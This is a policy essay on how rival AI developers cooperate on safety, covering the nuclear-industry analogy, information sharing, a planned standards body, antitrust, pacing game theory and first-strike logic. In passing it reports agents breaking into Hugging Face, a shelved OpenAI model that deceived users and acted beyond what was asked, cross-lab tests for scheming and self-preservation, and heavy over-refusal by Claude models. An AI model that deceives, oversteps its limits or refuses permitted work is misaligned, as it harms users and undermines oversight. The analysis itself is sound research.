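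By the end of 1979, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share incident reports. About every two years, a team spends a couple of weeks at each plant. The team includes staff on loan from other utilities, so anyone hiding a plant's problems has to fool people who run similar plants. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It doesn't make the grades public, but it reveals them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, and the utilities' mutual insurer charges lower premiums for plants with good grades.

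Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because another meltdown at any plant could have ruined the whole industry. Even so, pressure from other utilities wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had much more influence after that. It told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives left.

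Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became far less frequent in the 1980s, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same years, so the drop can't be attributed to INPO alone. Inspectors from both organisations also missed corrosion at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining.

When the utilities founded INPO, most of them were regional monopolies, so teaching another utility a safer procedure didn't lose them any customers. Many reactors have sold power in competitive markets since the late 1990s, and INPO has kept working, which is encouraging for safety cooperation between AI developers. But no utility expects to invent a reactor that will put all the others out of business.

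AI companies also depend less clearly on each other's safety than nuclear operators do. The Hugging Face incident brought calls for regulation that would affect every frontier developer, as a nuclear accident would for every plant operator. But customers frightened by OpenAI's agents could switch to Anthropic's, so a company may benefit from a rival's accident if it isn't too serious. AI also has no equivalent of the NRC to step in when peer pressure fails.

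### Choosing what to share

Cooperation can itself be dangerous if it helps a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest checking a proposed area of joint work for three kinds of harm. The work might advance AI capabilities, everywhere or for the rival in particular, or it might expose secrets. It might also let a partner do damage, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden weakness it could use later) in software that both sides rely on.

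They conclude that research on verification and shared protocols may be particularly suitable. The table gives rough ratings, based on their test, for four kinds of work that AI developers have done or discussed.

| Joint work | Improves a rival's models | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for verification | little | some | some |
| Protocols for evaluation | little | little, except for weapons tests | little |
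| Incident reports | little | some | some, until the fault is fixed |
| Alignment research | often | some | some |

A verification device might record whether a data centre is training a large model. Its owner will worry that it reveals too much, and the other side will worry that the owner has tampered with it. To check, both sides can take some of the devices apart. If someone has altered one device in ten, an inspector who opens twenty at random has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that was altered.

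Evaluation protocols are safer to share because they describe how to run a test, such as how many attempts to give a model or how to keep it from recognising that it is being tested. The questions can be more sensitive, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains clues about how to make one. Bucknall and colleagues warn that such tests may reveal information relevant to national security.

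Incident reports could prevent the kind of failure that preceded Three Mile Island. If five companies have the same fault in their agents and don't share reports, each may discover it through its own accident. But a detailed account of how agents broke into a computer system could help someone repeat the attack. Software companies usually handle this by reporting a weakness privately and publishing it after a fix is available. American AI developers could do the same with each other fairly easily. It would be harder between American and Chinese developers, since either government might want to use the weakness before anyone fixed it.

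Joint alignment research, meaning work on making models pursue the goals people intend, does worst on the test. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, came partly from safety research. It also made chatbots much more useful, and Bucknall and colleagues cite it as an example of safety work that improves performance.

Their test deliberately leaves out the benefits of cooperation, so an area can do badly on it and still be worth sharing. In the early 1960s, by their account, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't fire a nuclear weapon. Similarly, a developer with a reliable way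 to stop agents from escaping a test environment would lose a small commercial advantage by sharing it, but would help protect its own systems, which a rival's escaped agents might attack.

The American and Chinese governments have mostly chosen the least risky form of cooperation, in which both make the same promise and each carries it out separately. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to show the other anything to comply, and neither can tell whether the other has complied. Researchers have gone further by writing papers together. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese scientists have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers since 2017.

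### What the developers have done together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum runs a fund for outside safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement among its members to share information about threats and weaknesses. Felstead (2025) observes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details about how the sharing works are public. Felstead's list of members did not include Musk's company.

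OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Each gave the other API access with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, willingness to help with harmful requests and self-preservation, among other things. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, mainly on whether they obeyed the right instructions, resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, made up facts or schemed against their users. The companies published their results on August 27.

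Each company reported weaknesses in its own models as well as its rival's. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, including planning attacks. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 percent of questions in one set of factual accuracy tests, so they made fewer false statements but were less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more wrong.

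The two companies couldn't fairly rank the models from these results. Anthropic had developed its tests largely on its own models, so it might have already trained out the faults it knew how to look for. The tests also used artificial situations, and models may behave differently in real ones. More importantly, as the International Center for Law & Economics notes, the companies tested only models they had already released. By then a fault could have reached millions of users, and neither company learned anything about what the other was building.

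The rivalry continued throughout. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. This is a clear example of two companies cooperating on safety despite their other disputes.

OpenAI and Anthropic later came close to testing each other's models again, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. They would learn more from a second round if it included unreleased models, but a company that tested a rival's next model would also learn how good it was and perhaps when to expect it. An outside tester that reported only the dangerous results would reduce this problem.

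### The planned standards body

The three companies' most ambitious plan is a permanent organisation. In July, Hassabis proposed an American-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the companies were already discussing such a body before Amodei's September essay. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on September 15.

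The companies first wanted the government involved. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting.

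The companies have tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and turn each company's voluntary promises into specific practices. It would also decide who is qualified to audit a developer, which matters more now that the White House Accord requires each company to hire an auditor. The working group hadn't decided whether the body should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group thought it had too few resources.

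By late September the group was considering candidates to lead the organisation, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, Biden's former science adviser. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody had set out what enforcement powers it would have.

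FINRA is a misleading model for an organization that lacks its powers. American law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or ban them from the industry. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. The AI companies' plan lets the industry write its own rules but leaves out most of the reasons to obey them. INPO also started without such powers, but the NRC backed it.

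Membership is another difficulty. 李 reports that the first assessments would probably not include Meta or many developers of open models, though later assessments could include them if their models were capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the body will become a barrier to competitors who had no say in its standards. A body that covers only the three founders, who volunteered, would leave much of the danger unaddressed because it would do little about the developers most likely to cut corners. Extending its rules to everyone, however, would make it look more like a barrier.

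### What competition law forbids and allows

American competition law affects how far rival AI developers can cooperate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification.

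Shared tests and incident reports would normally get the more lenient treatment, as long as companies don't use them to exchange prices or product plans. Congress has also limited the damages for companies that notify the government of a joint research venture. If they lose a lawsuit over it, they pay only actual damages rather than the usual triple damages. A 2004 law gives similar protection to standards organisations, but not to their member companies. The organisation must follow open and balanced procedures, so three developers writing standards in private would have trouble qualifying.

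A joint slowdown is much riskier, as Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains. In form, it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. The danger depends on how they design it:

- If each company decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. But the others may carry on.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests can trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend. A court might still object that one company's failed test stops another company's work.
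- If the companies promise each other to pause, a court could treat the promise as an illegal limit on output.

A more effective pause would be easier to prove in court as an agreement, because the written commitments, inspections and penalties that companies need to trust each other are also the evidence a lawyer suing them would want. Felstead also doubts that courts would accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. A court might take into account that an uncontrolled AI system could harm far more people than an unsafe building, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

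Regulators have done only a little to reduce the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them, and in February 2026 they asked for advice on new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, responded by asking for guidance on AI safety and security. In July the Justice Department resumed answering companies that ask in advance whether a plan is likely to get them sued, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). A favourable answer would be useful, but it wouldn't stop a state government or a private company from suing.

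### Whether the companies need an exemption

The companies have taken different positions on antitrust law. Lehane said in September that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google, and pointed to the airlines' long record of cooperating on safety, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Anthropic has asked the government for clearer rules on what AI companies may do together, and Google endorsed a bill that would create an antitrust exemption.

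Much of this disagreement depends on what the exemption would cover. Lehane is probably right about common tests and incident reports, which resemble what airlines do. But the second of Amodei's three steps includes limits on the speed of progress, and airlines don't agree to fly less until everyone is safer. Agreeing to such limits carries enough legal risk that a cautious company would want either an exemption or a law requiring it to slow down. Felstead considers a legal requirement the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

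Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the exemption bill on July 23, 2026, with a matching bill in the House. Their announcement, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a way to stop Chinese developers from copying American models. But the text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), also covers help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that create these risks.

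For such risks, companies could share information in good faith. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI, provided they first sent the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. All but an "insubstantial part" of their purpose would have to be reducing the risk. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they met these conditions. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if they failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to make the risks worse overall.

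By mid-September lawmakers had added the measure to the annual defence bill, according to a source cited in the Claims Journal report. The report described the chance of any AI proposal passing by the end of the year as slim. Even if the measure passes, it will only permit a slowdown, so a company that would lose money by waiting could still refuse.

### The danger of a safety cartel

Critics of the exemption think the companies want it for other reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Three companies that agree to release models more slowly can spend less on computing and charge more for their existing models, while describing all of this as caution.

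Two antitrust cases against carmakers show how cooperation on a shared danger can go wrong. In the 1950s American manufacturers agreed to share patents on equipment to reduce smog. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest, alleging that they had used the arrangement to avoid competing to install the equipment. The companies settled without admitting the allegation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over technical meetings with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies had agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

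The carmakers' agreements slowed safety equipment while car sales continued. AI companies could slow safety work in the same way, without delaying any model, by adopting a standard they all already meet and treating it as enough. A standards body can make this harder by publishing its standards, giving votes to people who don't work for developers, and leaving each company free to exceed them. INPO's practice of keeping grades secret would be a poor example here, although secrecy probably makes engineers more candid about their mistakes.

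The U.S. Senate exemption bill explicitly bans companies from using the exemption to fix prices or divide up a market when they share information, but not when they agree on a delay, where the temptation is greater. Its requirement that safety be the companies' only real purpose would still rule out an obvious cartel. But the bill keeps the notices secret, so customers and competitors might never learn that companies had agreed to wait, and it sets no limit on how long a delay may last.

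Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more disciplined arrangement in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and tells the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once they meet safety thresholds set in advance. Because test results decide when the pause starts and ends, companies would find it much harder to use as cover for raising prices, provided they don't run the tests themselves.

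## When slowing down is in a rival's own interest

Companies might slow down without any agreement if each expected to lose by racing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down. The paper, dated September 24, begins with Amodei's first essay on pacing, which appeared twelve days earlier.

### A race with a safety threshold

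In the game, each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed, and can change its speed at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed $g$ that is slower than full speed. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Once its capability exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate may rise as the gap between capability and safety grows.

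The risk depends only on the leader, so a firm in second place can't reduce it by slowing down. If the leader pauses, the danger remains until the safety threshold catches up with the leader's existing models.

Until a disaster, firm $i$ earns profits at the rate

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

where $A_i$ is its own capability and $A_j$ is its rival's. The number $\alpha$ measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and $\beta$ how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that $\alpha$ is larger, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing in the game, which leaves the risk of disaster as the only reason to slow down.

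A firm that follows the racing strategy goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, what a firm does depends on its position:

- If it is behind, it goes at full speed until it catches up.
- If it is ahead, it may race a little further, but then it waits for safety or its rival to catch up.
- If the firms are level and on the safety threshold, both advance at speed $g$.
- If they are level and above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up, unless it is so far behind that waiting would cost more than racing.

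So development continues under pacing, but the leader loses its lead. Critics of Amodei's plan, by contrast, expect that plan to preserve Anthropic's lead. A company that wants to slow down and stay ahead is asking its rival for more than it would get from pacing.

### When each strategy holds

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.3 and $g$ is 0.5, with time in years. A year at full speed then raises a firm's own profits by about 65 percent and lowers its rival's by about 26 percent. Suppose also that the hazard rate is a constant $\lambda$ whenever the frontier is above the threshold, and that firms discount future profits at a rate $r$ of 0.3 a year. For two firms that start level on the threshold, the value of all future profits, as a multiple of current yearly profits, is

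$$R = \frac{1}{r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P = \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}$$

where $R$ is for joint racing and $P$ is for joint pacing. Racing makes profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, or 0.1 a year, but exposes both firms to the hazard. Joint pacing therefore pays more once the hazard rate exceeds 0.1.

If its rival will race regardless, a leader that slows to speed $g$ loses $(1-g)\alpha$, or 0.25 a year, because its own profits grow more slowly while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. It gains from slowing down alone only if the hazard rate exceeds 0.25.

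| Hazard rate above the threshold | In the example | Strategies that can last |
|---|---|---|
| below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | below 0.10 | racing only |
| between the two cutoffs | 0.10 to 0.25 | racing or pacing |
| above $(1-g)\alpha$ | above 0.25 | pacing only |

"Can last" here means that neither firm could do better by changing only its own strategy. In the middle range of risk, both firms prefer joint pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Public promises to slow down could matter most in this range, because they may change what each firm expects. At lower risk, a promise would go against both firms' interests, and at higher risk, they would have reason to slow down without one.

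These cutoffs are alarmingly high. A hazard rate of 0.1 a year means a 63 percent chance of disaster within ten years, and at any lower rate, the two firms in the example still do better by racing. The firms count only their own lost profits, so the public would want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to others.

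My numbers for profits and safety are invented, of course, and others would move the cutoffs.

 

If safety work advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, for example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.10, because pacing would sacrifice less growth. Fiercer competition for the same customers also lowers the first cutoff. With $\beta$ at 0.45, the firms would do better by pacing together once the hazard rate reached 0.025, since most of what each firm gained by racing would come from the other. The second cutoff would stay at 0.25, so the range in which the firms could end up either racing or pacing would be much wider.

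Firms may also put off slowing down until it is too late. With a hazard rate of 0.15, two evenly matched firms in the example will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes less than about a year. If the wait is longer, they lose too much growth and spend too long exposed to the danger of their existing models. Amodei has asked for an extra year or two, which is at or beyond that limit.

### Why a shared gain doesn't prevent cheating

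At a hazard rate of 0.15, joint pacing is worth 5 years of current profits to each firm and joint racing is worth 4. If each firm had to choose a speed once and keep to it, these would be the payoffs to the firm in the left-hand column:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 5 | 2 |
| **Firm races** | 10 | 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and pacing can last only because firms can react to each other. If the rival notices at once and races from then on, a firm that breaks away gets 4 instead of 10, so it has no reason to try. Racing is enough of a punishment without sabotaging the other firm's data centres.

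A rival can't react to progress it doesn't see. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay of $L$ years between developing a model and releasing it, during which only its developer knows how capable it is. In the example, a firm that starts racing in secret can expect

$$B(L) = 10 - 6e^{-0.1L}$$

With a delay of one year this comes to about 4.6, so cheating isn't worthwhile, but with a delay of three years it rises to about 5.6 and cheating becomes worthwhile. Pacing is sustainable only if the delay is no longer than about 1.8 years. If the hazard rate were 0.11, just above the first cutoff, that limit would be about four months.

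Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example. METR published its findings about Anthropic a week after its work there ended. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and pacing would require similar reports on every company near the frontier.

In this version of the game, hidden models are harmless until their developer releases them. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a company that races in secret may face the danger well before it earns anything. That makes cheating less attractive than the formula implies. On the other hand, a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which the game leaves out.

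### How well the game fits the industry

There are more than two frontier developers, and any of them could take the lead and bring back the danger. If each company independently had a 90 percent chance of sticking to pacing, the chance that all of them would do so would be 81 percent with two companies and 59 percent with five.

If companies slow to half speed, a Chinese developer that starts six months of full-speed progress behind them and continues at full speed would catch up within a year. It might then slow down too, if it feared the same disaster. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but a government that cares about rank may accept risks that a company wouldn't. Open-weight models are another problem, because their developer can't stop others from building on them.

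The firms in the game also know exactly where the safety threshold is, which real companies may not. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, calls rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe. Two companies could both follow the pacing strategy and still behave differently, because one that thinks it is below the threshold should go at full speed.

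Measuring capability is hard too. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on November 22, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI measures this on private code that it keeps out of training, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). Its models' loss, the logarithm of perplexity, has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and they began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

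Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 that each company tests on its own code, so the scores aren't comparable. He also pointed out that perplexity describes a model before the later stages of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push companies to do more late-stage training, much as the limit on missile launchers led to more warheads on each missile. Kaplan thinks this "may be a more dangerous path".

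Safety work doesn't advance at a fixed rate either. A company that pauses can move researchers and computing power to safety, which makes pausing more useful than it is in the game. But some safety research requires studying more capable models, so a long pause could delay it.

Finally, no firm in the game ever wins outright. A firm that falls behind may never catch up, but it keeps earning profits until a disaster. The threat of a later race won't deter a company that expects the winner to take everything.

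### An experiment with a prize for winning

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a race that does have a winner. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played companies racing in pairs, and each could see the other's choices and progress.

In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a winner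 who had always chosen Unsafe, and proportionally lower for one who had chosen Unsafe less often.

The prize made a little cheating very attractive. In a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win outright and could expect about 99 points, even in the highest-risk group. But if both always chose Unsafe in that group, they could expect only about 7 points each.

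From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in each of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The higher figure in the 10 percent group is hard to interpret because the researchers added that group later and about 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

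The finding in the paper's title comes from a search through the data after these predictions had failed. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The effect also disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe.

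The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player with an otherwise even chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 65 percent chance of doing so. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, and the same problem makes it hard to show that one dispute between states causes the next. In a different model that gave each pair its own general tendency, the estimated effect was less than half as large and fell just short of statistical significance.

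The experiment is better evidence of how AI developers might compete for a prize than of how they might respond to the risk of a shared disaster. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so players had no reason to fear a rival's carelessness. That fear makes pacing worthwhile in Fudenberg and Koh's game. The experiment does suggest that people may race even when each would earn far more if both held back.

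### OpenAI's pauses and the autumn releases

OpenAI had slowed down before the chief executives' statements in September. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted a large run on August 28, once new security requirements were in place.

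OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

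Other releases continued. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28, when only selected users had access. By the time Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were ahead.

OpenAI's behaviour in August looks like the pacing strategy, since it paused when it judged its safeguards inadequate and resumed when it thought they had caught up. But OpenAI could also have been protecting itself. Another break-in by its agents would have hurt it more than anyone else in the industry, and a model that deceives its users is a worse product. A company with those worries would hold a model back whatever it expected its rivals to do. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also caused only a short delay, since its replacement arrived about a month after the planned date.

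Google's rush is even less informative, because its flagship model was months behind schedule in August, and a firm that is behind goes at full speed under both of Fudenberg and Koh's strategies. The experiment also gives some reason to expect a company that is behind to take more risks. The strategies differ in what a company does after catching up, and Google's lead was too short to show what Google would do.

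### What release dates can show

A developer's releases can suggest that it is speeding up even when it has paused its most advanced work. OpenAI released three models in September, but Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that it had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted in The Rupture Brief.

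A release reflects training that took place weeks or months earlier, and companies can make several products from one large training run. Companies that pace themselves can still release a steady stream of better models, because they keep improving at the speed of safety work. Frequent changes in first place don't prove a race either, because if several companies improve at the same moderate speed but release on different dates, each will lead for a while after its own release.

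A gap between releases doesn't prove restraint either. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September because Astra was using so much computing power. Discussing the lull in August, Siegler also mentioned a shortage of computing power as a possible cause, along with a wish to control spending before selling shares.

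Gaps in releases can also arise by chance. Suppose a company releases an average of about six models every three months, at random times. If it halved its pace, it would release about three. But even at the old pace, it would release three or fewer in about 15 percent of three-month periods.

Release dates are most useful for checking a specific promise. If companies had agreed to release nothing for three months, the autumn's releases would show that they had broken the agreement. A cancelled launch is also informative if the company had already set a date, as OpenAI had for GPT-6.1 Astra, because outsiders can see what the company gave up, though its reasons still matter. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic described its June release of a safer version of Mythos as "deliberately more conservative", but competitors can't tell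 from a safer public version whether the company is training its next model more slowly.

To check that, they would need to know how much computing power each company uses for training, how capable its unreleased models are, and which training runs it has stopped. OpenAI has published some of this about itself, and METR has published some of it about Anthropic. No outsider has yet published the same measurements for all the leading developers, so it isn't possible to tell whether the industry slowed between September and December.

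## What gives rivals a reason to attack first, and what removes it

AI companies tend to hurry when they can't tell how fast a competitor is moving, and governments in the same position sometimes attack. An attack is preemptive if a state makes it because it expects the other side to attack very soon. The usual example is Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in the Sinai. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and the usual example is Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981.

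Fear of an imminent attack and fear of long-term decline need different remedies. Reassurance may calm a government that wrongly expects an attack tomorrow. But if a government expects to be much weaker in ten years, it may want to attack now even if it believes its rival's assurances that no attack is coming soon.

### Reciprocal fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how two sides that want peace can end up fighting. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder believes this. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

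It can be put into numbers. Here are the payoffs to a government that must choose without knowing what its rival will do:

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | −10 |
| **Strike** | 6 | −6 |

The government does best when both sides hold back, so it has no wish to attack for its own sake. But if an attack is coming, striking as well is less bad than waiting for it. If $p$ is the chance that the rival strikes, the government can expect

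$$10(1-p) - 10p = 10 - 20p \qquad \text{or} \qquad 6(1-p) - 6p = 6 - 12p$$

from holding back and from striking. Striking is better once $p$ exceeds 0.5.

Now suppose the government protects its forces so well that it loses 7 instead of 10 if it is struck while holding back. Holding back is then worth $10-17p$, and striking is the better choice only when $p$ exceeds 0.8. The government is just as afraid of its rival as before, but it can now risk waiting to see what the rival does.

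Fear can also build on itself. Suppose each side thinks the other is equally likely to be any of five kinds of government. One kind always attacks. Each of the other four attacks if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above its threshold, which is 15 percent for the most nervous kind and 35, 55 and 75 percent for the rest. The aggressive kind alone makes the chance 20 percent, which is enough to provoke the most nervous kind. That raises the chance to 40 percent, which provokes the next, and so on until every kind attacks. If the most nervous kind had a threshold of 25 percent instead of 15, only the aggressive kind would attack.

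### How often states attack first

Preemptive wars are much rarer than this reasoning might suggest. Dan Reiter (1995), in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, examined the wars between states since 1816 and found only three that began with preemption: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. In all three, the attacker also had other reasons to fight.

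Reiter's explanation is that striking first harms the attacker politically. On the morning of October 6, 1973, Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, and the head of the army asked to bomb first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because Israel would need American help and might not get it if Israel appeared to have started the war. In the example's terms, $p$ was close to 1, but the expected loss of American support made striking first worth less.

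A count of wars can't show how often the fear of attack made a crisis worse without starting a war, or how leaders would behave if they had minutes to decide instead of hours. Still, three cases in almost two centuries are good evidence that most governments can be very afraid of an attack without attacking first.

Preventive attack has a different logic, which James Fearon set out in the same 1995 article on why rivals fail to strike bargains. If a prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 15 by fighting, whether or not it won, a government with a 70 percent chance of winning today can expect 55 from fighting now. If its chance will fall to 20 percent within ten years, fighting then would be worth only 5. Its rising rival could promise it a permanent share of 60, and both would be better off than if they fought now. But once the rival is strong, it can cut that share to little more than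 5, and the government would still do better to accept than to fight. Unless something makes the promise binding, the government has a reason to attack while it is still likely to win.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear programme. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they found that states were more likely to do so if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policies were far apart. Many of the attacks came during wars already under way.

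The United States and China met all these conditions in the early 1960s, and Washington considered an attack. In July 1963, while negotiating the test ban in Moscow, the American envoy Averell Harriman tried to learn whether Khrushchev would tolerate or even join action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Fuhrmann and Kreps's conditions are therefore better for predicting which states will consider an attack than which will carry one out.

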